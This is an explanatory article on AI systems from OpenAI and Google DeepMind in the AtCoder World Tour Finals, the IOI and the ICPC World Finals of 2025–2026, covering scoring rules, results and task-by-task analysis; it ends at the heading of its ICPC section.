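# OpenAI and Google DeepMind systems in the elite programming contests of 2025

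## The three contests and how they score an entry

In competitive programming, people race to solve set problems by writing computer programs. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind entered AI systems in three of the sport's hardest events. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* covered the July final of the Japanese contest site AtCoder, where an OpenAI system came second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak. OpenAI then reported a gold-medal score at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the world championship for school students. In September, at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems and Google DeepMind's Gemini solved ten. Willison (2025) quotes both companies on their results.

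### From problem to verdict

A contestant reads a problem that describes a task, the form of the input and how large the input can get, then writes a program and sends it to the judge. The judge is software that compiles the program, runs it on inputs the contestant cannot see (the hidden tests), and returns a verdict or a score. Nobody marks the reasoning, so a program that passes every hidden test counts as correct even if its author could not prove that it works, and a program based on a good idea can score nothing because of one bug.

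Making a program fast enough is often the hard part. For example, a problem might require finding whether any two numbers in a list of a million add up to a certain total. Trying every pair takes about 500 billion checks, which would take an ordinary computer several minutes. Sorting the list first and then checking pairs from both ends inward takes tens of millions of steps, well under a second. Both methods give the right answer, but only the second would pass under a two-second time limit. The IOI sets its limits generously, for example at double what the expected solution needs, so passing usually depends on the choice of algorithm rather than how efficiently it is coded.

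Contestants can test a program on their own machine before they submit it. The IOI supplies a sample grader with each problem, but it often just prints the program's answer without checking whether the answer is right. To check that before using a submission, contestants have to write their own tests.

### AtCoder's World Tour Finals

AtCoder invites 24 players to Tokyo for its World Tour Finals, 12 in an algorithm division and 12 in a heuristic division. It chose the 2025 finalists for repeated high finishes in its 2024 contests. Only a top-30 finish earns points towards an invitation. On the scale AtCoder published for the following year, a win earns 100 points and twelfth place earns 22.

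Problems in the algorithm division have exact answers, and a program either solves them within the time and memory limits or fails. Finalists in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Algorithm* had 300 minutes for five problems worth 800 to 2,000 points each. OpenAI's 2025 entry competed in the heuristic division, which sets a single problem that in practice has no right answer.

A small delivery problem shows how that can be. A van starts at one corner of a 3 km by 4 km rectangle and must deliver a parcel to each of the other three corners, then return. There are only three possible round trips, counting a route and its reverse as one: 14 km around the edge, and 16 or 18 km using the diagonals. A judge could therefore reject any answer other than 14 km. With parcels for 20 different addresses, there are about 1.2 billion billion round trips, and a computer checking a billion per second would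 need almost 40 years. Mathematicians have much better exact methods for this basic problem, but extra conditions, such as several vans, delivery windows or loads that must come off in order, can make those methods impractical too.

A programmer therefore writes a heuristic, a rule of thumb that finds good routes but not necessarily the best one. The program might always choose the nearest remaining address, then keep swapping stops as long as this shortens the route. The organisers don't know the best possible route, so the judge scores each entry by its total distance, and a 210 km route beats a 214 km one.

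Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* describes this class of problem as one whose true optimum is infeasible to compute. The company builds AI agents that enter AtCoder's regular heuristic contests. It says these contests last from four hours to two weeks and usually pose industrial problems such as logistics and factory scheduling.

The 2025 final ran for ten hours on 16 July. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic*, finalists could resubmit without penalty if they waited five minutes between submissions. The ranking shown during such a final is provisional, and a system test on further inputs determines the result afterwards. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, the system test scores only a contestant's last valid submission and reuses none of the inputs behind the provisional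 ranking. Tuning a program to those inputs is therefore a poor strategy.

A heuristic contest has no perfect score, so a raw score means little on its own. The result is an entry's rank, which depends on who else took part.

### The International Olympiad in Informatics

Each country can send up to four students to the IOI, who compete individually. The IOI's *Regulations* (2024) restrict entry to people who were in secondary school in the last months of the previous year and are no older than twenty. The IOI counted 330 contestants from 84 countries at the 2025 contest in Sucre, Bolivia.

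They faced six problems, three on each of two five-hour days. Each problem was worth 100 points, for a total of 600. Problems are divided into subtasks, which are easier versions that earn part of the 100 points. In the example of the million numbers, a subtask might limit the list to a thousand, and the slow program would pass it.

For each subtask, the judge takes the program's worst result on any test, so a program that fails one test normally gets no points for that subtask. The contestant keeps the best score on each subtask across all submissions. In the IOI's example, a problem has two subtasks. One program earns 30 and 10 points on them, the next earns 0 and 40, and the final score is 30 + 40 = 70, although each program alone earned only 40. Another submission can therefore never lower the score, and a contestant doesn't need a single program that solves every subtask.

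Contestants can make at most 50 submissions per problem, and no more than one a minute until the last 15 minutes, which limits guessing. After each submission, they see their score on every subtask. For a subtask that the program did not fully solve, the judge also returns the number of one failed test and the kind of failure (a wrong output, a time-out, a crash), but does not reveal what the test contained. Using this feedback to reconstruct the hidden tests and then fitting a program to them counts as cheating, as does any use of the internet. Even a single "ping", which only checks that another machine is there, can get a contestant disqualified.

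### The ICPC World Finals

In the ICPC, university teams of three students share one computer for five hours. Teams qualify through regional contests. The results archive CPHOF lists 139 teams at the 2025 World Finals in Baku, Azerbaijan, where they worked on twelve problems.

The judges either accept or reject a program, with no subtasks or partial credit, so a program that works on nearly every hidden test still earns no credit for that problem. They label each rejection as a compilation error, run-time error, time limit exceeded or wrong answer.

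Teams rank by the number of problems they solve. To break ties the ICPC adds up penalty time, and the lower total wins. Each solved problem contributes the minutes from the start of the contest to the accepted submission, plus 20 minutes for every earlier rejected attempt at it (a program that fails to compile costs nothing). Take two invented teams that solve three problems each:

| | Team A | Team B |
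|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | accepted at minute 30 | accepted at minute 20 |
| Problem 2 | accepted at minute 80 | accepted at minute 70 |
| Problem 3 | accepted at minute 150 | accepted at minute 140, after two rejected attempts |
| Problem 4 | no attempt | five rejected attempts, never solved |
| Penalty time | 30 + 80 + 150 = 260 | 20 + 70 + 140 + 40 = 270 |

Team A ranks higher, although Team B finished every problem ten minutes sooner. Team B's five failures on problem 4 add no penalty time, because only solved problems count toward it. In Baku, the University of Tokyo and Beijing Jiaotong University each solved ten problems, and Tokyo took second place because it had less penalty time, 1,116 minutes to Beijing Jiaotong's 1,425.

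Rejected attempts never reduce the number of solved problems, so a count such as "twelve out of twelve" doesn't show how many attempts it took.

### Exhibition entries and gold-level scores

All the AI systems were exhibition entries rather than official contestants. Each received a score on the same problems as the human contestants but had no place in the official ranking and could not win prizes. *AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic Announcement* (atcoder_official, 2025), which AtCoder posted on the contest site Codeforces on the eve of the July final, called OpenAI's part a "special exhibition match" and named OpenAI as a sponsor of the event. AtCoder publishes detailed standings both with and without OpenAI. OpenAI's system is second in the standings that include it, and the human just below it is second in the official ranking.

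Staff can watch an exhibition entry made onsite but not one made online, and the 2025 IOI accepted online entries on the honour system.

A gold-level score is one that would have earned a human contestant a gold medal, though no AI system received a medal. The cut-off depends on how the human contestants did that year. At the IOI, it is the highest score that still gives gold to at least a twelfth of them. A twelfth of the 330 contestants in 2025 is 27.5, so 28 won gold, and the cut-off was 438.30 points. That is 73% of the maximum, so an entry could reach gold level while missing more than a quarter of the points. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) gives the cut-off for the 2026 contest as 361.12.

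ICPC gold goes to the top four teams, however many problems they solve. In 2025, Tsinghua University took fourth place with nine solved problems and a total time of 865 minutes. Thirteen more teams solved nine but did not get gold. Among them, Peking University missed it by 22 minutes, slightly more than the penalty for one rejected attempt. Ficek and colleagues set the ICPC gold threshold at nine solved problems, which is generous because an entry with nine would also have needed to match Tsinghua's time. An entry with ten would have ranked above Tsinghua regardless of time.

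### Why companies enter live contests

Developers test models on old contest problems, but the solutions are on the internet, and language models learn from text collected there. The IOI, for example, posts its problems, test cases and solutions after the contest. A newer model that solves one of those problems may have worked out an algorithm or reproduced a solution from its training data, and its score would be the same in both cases.

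Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA kept the 2025 IOI and ICPC problems out of their fine-tuning data. Readers have to trust that filter, and it doesn't rule out that the base models had already seen the problems in earlier training. The team had also used IOI 2025 to choose among designs for its competition system, so that contest could no longer serve as a neutral test of the finished version. For a cleaner test, they ran the system on the IOI 2026 problems before the organisers made them public. It scored 535.4 out of 600, above the best human's 498.27.

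Memorised solutions cannot explain a score like that, because no solution was available to train on. The same reasoning applies to the live entries of 2025, provided the problems stayed secret until the start. To prevent leaks at the IOI, national team leaders, who see the problems early to translate them, may have no contact with their students from then until the end of the contest day.

Using new problems rules out little beyond copied answers. An old technique may still solve a new problem, and human finalists also prepare by practising on past problems. New problems also don't show whether a person helped. The NVIDIA team describes its 2026 run as unofficial and unsupervised, so the claim that it had no human help rests on the team's own account.

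The human contestants' results matter because the difficulty of a new problem is hard to judge until strong people have tried it. None of the 139 university teams in Baku solved all twelve problems. One team solved eleven, 17 solved nine or more, and the median team solved six.

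## AtCoder's optimisation final: second place in 2025, first in 2026

AtCoder's 2025 heuristic final ran from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. Tokyo time. Dębiak, who competes as Psyho, beat OpenAI's system by about 9.5%. In July 2026, OpenAI won both the heuristic and algorithm divisions by wide margins.

### Robots, walls and groups

In AtCoder's *Group Commands and Wall Planning*, between 10 and 100 robots stand on a 30-by-30 grid, each with its own destination. The grid may already contain up to two long walls. The aim is to get every robot to its destination with as few commands as possible.

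An individual command moves one robot by one cell. A group command moves every robot in a group by one cell in the same direction, and it counts as one command regardless of the group's size. A robot stays put if a wall or another robot blocks it. Before the first move, the contestant's program may add walls between any adjacent cells and divide the robots into groups, but it can't change the walls or groups after that.

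Group commands offer most of the possible savings. Two random cells on this grid are about 20 steps apart on average, so moving 100 robots one at a time takes around 2,000 commands. If every command moved all 100 robots closer to their destinations, a few dozen commands might be enough. But a group command moves the whole group the same way, and the robots' destinations lie in all directions.

Added walls help because a robot that runs into one stops while the rest of its group moves on. For example, suppose two robots in columns 2 and 5 of the same row have to reach columns 4 and 6. Moving them individually takes three commands. If they are in one group and there is a wall on the right side of column 6, two commands to the right are enough. The first moves them to columns 3 and 6, and the second moves the left robot to column 4 while the wall holds the other in column 6.

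With 100 robots, a wall that stops one robot in the right place may also stop another that needs to keep going. The grid has 1,740 places where a wall can stand, so there are 2 to the power of 1,740 possible layouts, a number with 524 digits, even before counting the choices of groups and moves.

The hard part of the task was moving many robots with shared commands. Some press coverage made it sound much easier. Tom's Hardware's *Human programmer beats OpenAI's custom AI in 10-hour marathon* (2025) described it as plotting a robot's path across the grid in the fewest moves, which textbook algorithms can do almost instantly for a single robot.

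The finalists wrote programs to plan the moves rather than planning them by hand. Each program had two seconds to read a new grid and print its walls, groups and commands. AtCoder supplied a generator for practice grids and a tool that animated a program's answer. A finalist could therefore change a program, run it on many new grids and see whether it needed fewer commands.

### From commands to points

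The raw score on a grid is the number of commands, plus 100 for every cell of distance between a robot's final position and its destination. Moving a robot the rest of the way usually takes about one command per cell, so leaving one short of its destination rarely improves the score.

The judge then turns raw scores into points by comparing the finalists. On each grid, the entry with the lowest raw score gets a billion points. Every other entry gets a billion times the lowest raw score, divided by its own raw score. If the best answer takes 200 commands, one that takes 250 earns 800 million points.

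During the ten hours, the judge ranked entries on 50 grids and recalculated everyone's points whenever a new submission arrived, so a finalist's score could drop because someone else had improved. Finalists had to wait five minutes between submissions, which limited each of them to about 120.

The final ranking came from the system test, which ran each finalist's last submission on 2,000 grids. AtCoder had chosen the grids in advance. The task page gave a cryptographic hash of the file of random seeds used to generate them, and AtCoder promised to release the file afterwards so that anyone could check it hadn't changed.

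### How the ten hours went

OpenAI's system ran without human help throughout the contest, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. It started strongly, lost the lead for a while, caught up, and fell behind Dębiak at the very end. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that it led for most of the ten hours. These leads were in the provisional ranking, which was based on 50 grids.

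It isn't clear exactly which model this was, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI had not said. heise online, citing Ars Technica, described it as "specially adapted" and comparable to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released earlier that year. The phrase "specially adapted" seems to conflict with The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), which reports that OpenAI has stressed that it didn't train its contest entries for each competition. The two accounts may both be right, because a model could have had extra training on optimisation problems without any training for this particular final.

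Dębiak had once worked for OpenAI, which made the competing model, and had helped develop OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2. He had also won the optimisation track of the TopCoder Open, another big contest series, four times. Tom's Hardware reports that he wrote his program in an ordinary code editor with basic autocomplete, and that seeing his score so close to the model's pushed him to try as hard as he could. He said he had slept about ten hours in three days.

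When time ran out, he led by 5.5%. He posted that the result was provisional but that his lead should be big enough. The next day, he posted that the official margin was 9.5%.

A shift of that size between the two rankings isn't very surprising. A program that fails completely on one grid can lose 2% of the maximum score in the provisional ranking, which used 50 grids, but at most 0.05% in the final ranking, which used 2,000. The provisional ranking was therefore much more sensitive to a few odd grids, so the final margin is the better estimate of how the two programs compared.

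### What the 9.5% means

Dębiak finished with 1,812,272,558,909 points and OpenAI's system with 1,654,675,725,406. The difference is 157,596,833,503 points, which is 9.5% of the system's score.

The maximum score was 2 trillion points, a billion for each of 2,000 grids, and only the best answer on a grid earned the full billion. Dębiak averaged 90.6% of the available points and the system 82.7%. Dębiak lost 9.4% of the points and could lose at most a billion per grid, so other entries must have beaten his on at least 188 grids. The real number is probably much higher, because an entry loses the full billion only when its program fails outright.

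If Dębiak's advantage had been the same on every grid, the margin would mean the system used 9.5% more commands on each, for example 219 where Dębiak used 200. But the advantage surely varied, and the total doesn't show whether the system was slightly worse on nearly every grid or much worse on one type.

The margin also depends on who else took part. Here is an invented contest with two grids, with points in billions:

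| | Grid 1 | Grid 2 | Points without C | Points with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 commands | 400 commands | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 |
| B | 400 commands | 240 commands | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 |
| C | 100 commands | 1,200 commands | | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 |

Without C, A beats B. C's excellent answer on the first grid halves the score for A's best result, which puts B ahead even though A's and B's programs are unchanged. With a dozen strong finalists and 2,000 grids, one entry is unlikely to have such a large effect. Still, the 9.5% figure is specific to these finalists and grids, so one can't compare it directly with a percentage from another contest.

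Reports differ on how many people finished behind the system. heise online counted ten in a field of twelve participants. But the list of finalists that AtCoder (2025) published the day before names twelve people, including Dębiak, in addition to OpenAI's system. With all twelve competing, eleven finished behind the system. Understanding AI also reports that Dębiak beat eleven other people as well as the model. Counting the system as one of the twelve would give heise online's figure.

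### One group and a set route

After the contest, Dębiak published an account of his solution, which 홍 (2026) drew on for a profile in a South Korean newspaper, *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'*. Dębiak thought that a program that worked out elaborate groups, routes and walls together would be too hard to write in ten hours. His program instead put the robots into a single group, moved it along a set route, and looked for better results by changing only the walls. At the end, it used individual commands for the robots that had not reached their destinations.

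The problem allows multiple groups, but if every robot is in one group and the route is fixed, only the walls determine where each robot ends up. A program can change a wall, replay the route and count the commands, including the individual ones needed at the end. If the total has gone down, it can keep the change and try another. Each trial is simple, so many fit into two seconds.

More generally, Dębiak preferred simple solutions because they are quick to write, so he could test and revise early and would waste less time if an idea was wrong. He recalled that other finalists filled several sheets of paper with calculations, while he had one sheet with a few doodles. He attributed this to intuition, by which he meant some twenty years of practice at such problems.

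Less information is available about the system's program. AtCoder's *Group Commands and Wall Planning (System Test) Editorial* (2025) does not explain anyone's solution. The best-known comparison comes from AtCoder's contest administrator, Yoichi Iwata, quoted in Tom's Hardware. He praised Dębiak's unusual method and said that the AI was very good at raw optimisation but "fell short of human creativity".

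Dębiak's comments support this. According to 홍, he saw the AI's ability to try changes in several directions at once as a strength. He thought people were good at judging which approach is promising and at developing an untested idea to the end.

This is a plausible account of how such a contest works. Once a program exists, contestants improve it largely by making changes and measuring the results, so a system that can try many changes in parallel has an advantage. Switching to a different approach is riskier because the first version of a new idea often scores worse than the polished version of an old one. A contestant who judges only by the score may therefore drop the new idea too early.

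But the 2025 result is weak evidence that the system lacked something people have. Eleven of the world's best human optimisers finished behind it, and at least one of them had trouble with exactly the step Iwata had in mind. In AtCoder's *【AWTF2026】Heuristic_English* (2026), a set of finalist profiles, the Japanese competitor Shun_PI wrote of having struggled the previous year and failed to find a good approach. Most of the field apparently found no better idea than the system's, though one person did. Dębiak warned against drawing firm conclusions from one contest, and said it was easy to imagine another problem on which the AI would win by a wide margin.

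### The 2026 heuristic final

OpenAI next appeared at the final in July 2026. In the meantime, an agent from Sakana AI had won one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests against 804 people.

In 2026, AtCoder spread the heuristic final over two days. First prize was a million yen, twice as much as in 2025, and the winner would receive an extra 600,000 yen, the "Humanity Prevails Award", for also beating OpenAI's system. According to Understanding AI, the organisers also chose a problem designed to help the human contestants.

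It didn't help enough. Dębiak wrote that OpenAI had "completely demolished human competitors". There is no simple percentage for the gap like the one from 2025. He guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the system's score, but stressed that this was hard to estimate.

Dębiak, the one person who had beaten OpenAI before, was not a 2026 finalist. The field was still very strong. Eight of the twelve finalists on AtCoder's list had also qualified in 2025, including terry_u16, the official runner-up that year, and montplusa, who had come fifth. The Georgian finalist nikaj gave "Not letting AI win" as an aim for the contest. If Dębiak's estimate of the gap is anywhere near right, OpenAI would probably have won even if he had competed.

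The longer format may have favoured the system somewhat. AtCoder accepted no submissions between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., but the rule covered only submissions, so a system could in principle have kept testing and improving its program while the other finalists slept. Whether OpenAI's system did so is not public. But extra time also gives people a chance to recover from a bad first idea, which was a serious danger in a ten-hour final.

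Iwata's view may still be correct about the 2025 system, since the 2026 system used a newer model. But the 2026 result counts against it as a claim about a lasting human advantage, because the organisers picked a problem with human strengths in mind and the system won easily.

The system may still have had worse ideas and made up for them with more tuning. A heuristic contest can't settle this, because good ideas and good tuning both improve the score. An algorithm contest is a better test, because tuning usually doesn't help a program built on the wrong idea.

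### The 2026 algorithm final

OpenAI did not enter AtCoder's algorithm division in 2025 because, according to Understanding AI, its models weren't good enough to compete there. It entered in 2026, when the algorithm final took place the day after the heuristic final ended.

Dębiak, whose commentary on X The Decoder followed, described the problems in this division as extremely heavy on thinking and fairly easy to turn into code. Finalists had seven hours, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)* (2026), compared with five the year before. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) gives the value of each problem, and the results fit those values as follows:

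| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | solved | solved |
| B | 900 | solved | solved |
| C | 1,500 | solved | not solved |
| D | 2,500 | solved after about three hours | solved |
| E | 2,500 | solved last | not solved |
| Total | 8,300 | 8,300 | 4,300 |

The Decoder gives both totals and reports that no human solved C or E. The best human must have solved the three problems worth 900, 900 and 2,500 points, since no other combination without C or E adds up to 4,300.

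The system solved A, B and C quickly, but two hours into the contest it had made several failed attempts at D and E. No human had solved more than one problem by then. The system solved D after about three hours and E some time in the remaining four hours, shortly after Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, had left the contest's livestream.

The failed attempts had very little effect on the system's result. Each one added five minutes to a penalty that only separates contestants with equal points, and nobody else was close to 8,300 points. Under these rules it makes sense to submit a program that might be wrong, but the system still had to find a correct and fast enough solution to each problem.

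This is fairly strong evidence that such systems can do more than tune. Problems D and E were unusually hard even for AtCoder, and the system needed a workable idea for each. It may have simply tried a great many ideas until one worked, which may not be what Iwata meant by creativity. But people also discard many ideas on hard problems, and the contest's scoring can't distinguish between the two.

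Dębiak thought that the AI had moved beyond the stage where it either solves a problem quickly or is completely helpless. A system at that stage mostly wastes extra time on a hard problem, but this one earned 5,000 of its 8,300 points in the extra hours it spent on D and E.

The table also shows that different problems were hard for the system and for the human finalists. None of the twelve finalists solved C, which the system solved quickly. At least one finalist solved D, which delayed the system for about three hours.

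During the livestream, Minaiev described the system as a model with a small scaffold, which is code that runs the model many times and handles its programs. The scaffold was meant to increase test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a problem rather than during training. Minaiev said that the model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release that week, and that the system had no internet access.

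Minaiev had expected the system to solve every problem, because in tests on earlier competitions it typically finished them all in under an hour. But the last two problems, D and E, were much harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen. Minaiev also said that six months earlier, OpenAI could not have solved most of the problems in this final. That estimate comes from the company that built the system, though it fits with OpenAI's absence from the division the year before.

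## OpenAI's gold-level score at the International Olympiad in Informatics

On 11 August 2025, less than four weeks after the AtCoder final, OpenAI announced that an AI system had outscored all but five of the 330 human contestants at the IOI. The system scored 533.29 points out of 600, about 95 above the gold cut-off of 438.30. OpenAI also said the system had come first among the AI entrants. The IOI had made AI companies wait a week after the closing ceremony before announcing their results, so that they would not distract from the students' results.

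OpenAI's system competed online, so the claim that nobody helped it has to be taken on trust. It had the same time and submission limits as the students. According to OpenAI, it could run code in a basic terminal but had no internet access. The IOI planned for online entrants to start an hour after the students.

The system was an ensemble of several models that worked on the same problems and pooled their outputs. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reports that these were general-purpose reasoning models, none trained specifically for the IOI. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the best of them was the model that had recently reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that the team had used it unchanged.

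A general-purpose model that nobody tailored to this contest may still have been trained on many programming problems. OpenAI also gave few details about the system. Two months later, NVIDIA researchers Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) noted in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* that OpenAI had disclosed neither its method nor how much computation it had used.

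### The score by task

Samadi and colleagues list OpenAI's scores on each task beside those of the winner, Hengxi Liu, and the top silver medallist, Maxim Tsoy, who came 29th. They also give the scores of their own system, GenCluster, which they ran on the same problems after the contest.

| Task | OpenAI | Liu (1st) | Tsoy (29th) | GenCluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souvenirs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
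| Triple Peaks | 75.29 | 100 | 44.83 | 87.66 |
| World Map | 93 | 100 | 100 | 72 |
| Festival | 100 | 100 | 82 | 82 |
| Migrations | 65 | 91.23 | 72.89 | 22.09 |
| Obstacles for a Llama | 100 | 100 | 37 | 83 |
| Total | 533.29 | 591.23 | 436.72 | 446.75 |

OpenAI's system fully solved three tasks. It lost 35 points on Migrations, 24.71 on Triple Peaks and 7 on World Map. Its score was well above the gold cut-off. Even with no points on Migrations, it would have earned gold with 468.29.

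Partial credit still made a big difference. The three fully solved tasks were worth 300 points, which would have been enough for bronze (252.00) but not silver (338.01). The students relied on partial credit too, so this isn't a reason to discount the system's rank. But a system can reach a gold-level score at the IOI without fully solving most of the problems, as GenCluster did with only one full solution out of six.

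The ranking by total score also doesn't hold on every task. GenCluster beat OpenAI's system by 12 points on Triple Peaks, and Tsoy beat it on World Map and Migrations.

### Migrations and its partial credit

OpenAI's system lost the most points on Migrations, the only task on which the winner lost any. A Chinese programming site has a copy of the full problem statement, Luogu's *P13539 [IOI 2025] Migrations*.

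A research team visits a series of dinosaur sites in a fixed order. Each new site connects to exactly one earlier site, and the team learns which one only on arrival. The connections form a tree. A museum can't see the tree but wants to know which two sites are farthest apart, measured by the number of connections between them. At each site, the team may send the museum one whole number from 1 to 20,000 or stay silent, and it may send at most 50 messages in total.

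The contestant writes the code for both the team and the museum. The judge runs the program first as the team and then as the museum, and the museum run receives only the messages and the sites they came from.

Keeping track of the farthest pair is the easier part, because when a new site joins the tree, either the old pair is still the farthest or the new site replaces one of its two ends. It is harder to tell the museum the answer with little communication. A program earns more points for keeping its largest message small and, at the top of the scale, for sending fewer messages.

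In the first of two subtasks, worth 30 points, the oldest site is always one end of a farthest pair, so the team only has to communicate the other end. The second, worth 70 points, covers every possible tree.

With 10,000 sites, as in the task statement's example, the obvious method is to wait until almost the end and send the numbers of the two sites. This is correct, but the numbers sent can be nearly 10,000, so the program earns only 10 points on the first subtask and about 12 on the second.

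A better method is to send the site numbers in binary, one digit at a time. Any number below 10,000 fits into 14 binary digits, so the team can describe two sites by sending one digit from each of the last 28 sites. The difficulty is that these 28 sites can themselves change the answer. Each signal therefore has to convey a digit (0 or 1) and one of three pieces of news:

- the farthest pair is unchanged
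- this site replaces the first end
- this site replaces the second end

That makes six possible signals. Silence can be one of them, so the team needs only the numbers 1 to 5. In the first subtask only one end can change, so there are four signals and the largest message is 3.

For the second subtask, a program whose largest message is Z earns 35 − 25 × log₄₀₀₀(Z/5) points if Z is at least 5. With Z = 5, the logarithm is zero, so the program earns 35 points. The first subtask gives all 30 points if the largest message is at most 4. Together these make 65 points, the score OpenAI's system received.

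The system's program may have worked differently, but its largest message in the second subtask was almost certainly 5. The only other way to reach 65 points is 10 + 55, and a program that earned 55 on all trees would also have earned the full 30 on the easier ones.

This method can work with fewer signals. If a new site replaces the end that the team is currently describing, the next digit of the old end no longer matters, so that case needs one signal instead of two. This leaves five signals and a largest message of 4. When the number of messages, M, is between 9 and 31, the second subtask is worth 70 − 30 × log₄(M/8) points. With 28 messages that comes to 42.89, for a total of 72.89, which is Tsoy's score.

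Working backwards from the other scores in the same way gives:

| | Largest message in subtask 2 | Messages in subtask 2 | Subtask 1 | Subtask 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCluster | 9,998 | at most 50 | 10 | 12.09 | 22.09 |
| OpenAI | 5 | at most 50 | 30 | 35 | 65 |
| Tsoy | at most 4 | 28 | 30 | 42.89 | 72.89 |
| Liu | at most 4 | 12 | 30 | 61.23 | 91.23 |
| Full marks | at most 4 | at most 8 | 30 | 70 | 100 |

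All four programs found the right pair of sites on every test and lost points only for inefficient communication. A correct but inefficient method can earn most of the points on a problem like this. Under the ICPC's all-or-nothing rules, all four would have received no credit if the problem had required eight messages.

OpenAI's system seems to have missed a fairly small improvement that a silver medallist found. Its subtask scores would have shown that there was room for one. The overall score doesn't show whether the system looked for a better method and failed or put its effort elsewhere. One task is also little evidence, and the same silver medallist scored 37 on Obstacles for a Llama, which the system solved completely.

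### From the 49th to the 98th percentile

OpenAI had also entered the 2024 IOI. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), its system scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. That was just short of a bronze medal if about half the contestants received medals, as they did in 2025. The Decoder describes it as a narrow miss. OpenAI's 2025 result was in the 98th percentile.

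OpenAI's system, an exhibition entry in 2025, scored below five students and above the other 325. It outscored 98.5% of the students, or 98.2% of the field if the system counts as a 331st contestant.

Percentiles are a better way to compare the two years than points. The gold cut-off rose from about 360 points in 2024 to 438.30 in 2025, so points were probably easier to get in 2025, which would account for some of the rise from 213 to 533 points. Percentiles largely correct for this because they compare each score with those of students who had the same problems.

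The percentile of OpenAI's system depends on which students took part. Bolivia was hard for some delegations to reach, and at the opening meeting the IOI's president said that 11 countries were known to be absent, according to the IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings 27 July 2025* (2025). At four students per country, that is up to 44 missing contestants. Even if three of them had beaten the system, it would still have finished ahead of 97.9% of the larger field, so the absences matter little to its percentile.

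More importantly, percentiles don't show how far apart the scores are. Scores are closer together in the middle of the table than at the top. In 2025, the 86 points between the bronze and silver cut-offs covered 82 places, or about one point per place. The 95 points between the gold cut-off and OpenAI's score covered only 23 places, or more than four points per place. OpenAI's system scored 58 points less than the winner, a large gap that spans less than two percentiles.

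In 2024, OpenAI used a model fine-tuned for the IOI and an elaborate, hand-designed procedure for choosing submissions. In 2025, it used general-purpose models with a much lighter scaffold. The difference in percentiles between the two years therefore reflects these changes in method as well as the improvement in the models.

The best evidence on what caused the rise is a test OpenAI ran between the two contests. An early version of its reasoning model o3 attempted the 2024 problems, with 50 submissions per problem and a simple rule for choosing them. It scored 395.64, nearly 183 points more than the 2024 entry. The problems and the students' scores were the same, so neither can explain the difference. The score was high enough for gold, which goes to roughly the top twelfth of contestants, so it was above about the 92nd percentile. Most of the rise from the 49th to the 98th percentile therefore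 happened before the 2025 contest, on the old problems.

OpenAI ran that test itself, after the problems were public. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* says the model's training data ended before the 2024 contest and that a search found none of the problems in it. Still, developers rerunning an old contest can try several methods and report the one that worked, while a live entrant gets only one attempt. The 2025 result makes the o3 score more believable, since a later system did even better against the other contestants on new problems.

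Brown suggested that within another year, a model might do better on its own than with any scaffold the team could design. OpenAI's winning system at AtCoder in July 2026 still had a small scaffold.

### The other AI entrants

OpenAI's claim that it came first among AI entrants is harder to interpret, because it isn't clear whom it beat. Under the IOI's rules for AI companies, published results should not mention any other AI company. OpenAI could therefore report its position but not name its rivals, and the IOI's minutes don't list them either.

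Even the number of entrants is uncertain. Before the contest, the IOI's president told its committee that one company would take part onsite and two online. On the eve of the first contest day, the president told the assembly of national delegations that there were four online. The second figure is probably more accurate because it is more recent. If OpenAI's claim covers both onsite and online entries, its system beat four others by the second figure, or two by the first.

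An IOI official said that the organisers had contacted more than six AI companies. OpenAI's first place among the AI entrants would be impressive if Google DeepMind took part, but would mean little if all the other entrants were much weaker. OpenAI's claim to have beaten all but five students is easy to interpret because the students' scores are public.

The IOI's organisers were probably able to check OpenAI's ranking among AI systems. The IOI added an interface to its contest software for AI entrants, so the organisers should have had the scores, and companies needed their approval before publishing results. But the organisers' records would confirm only the order of the scores, not how each online entrant produced its programs.

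The other live entrants seem not to have disclosed their results, at least at first. When Samadi and colleagues reviewed earlier work in October 2025, they cited only one other AI result from that year's IOI, which was OpenAI's.

NVIDIA's team scored 446.75 with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The team used GenCluster to generate 5,000 programs with the model for each subtask and then choose up to 50 submissions per problem. The score would have placed 26th among the students. It doesn't affect OpenAI's claim to first place, because the team ran the system after the contest. But it suggests that a freely available model could reach gold level only a few months later, given enough computation. The team also described its method in full, so others can try to reproduce the result, which they can't do with OpenAI's.

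However, this gold is less secure than OpenAI's. The score comes from a single run and is only 8.45 points above the cut-off, so another run might have fallen short. Samadi and colleagues also compared seven ways of choosing submissions on these problems, and only two reached gold level. A live entrant would have had to pick one without knowing how each would score.

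## The ICPC World Finals: twelve problems for OpenAI, ten for Gemini

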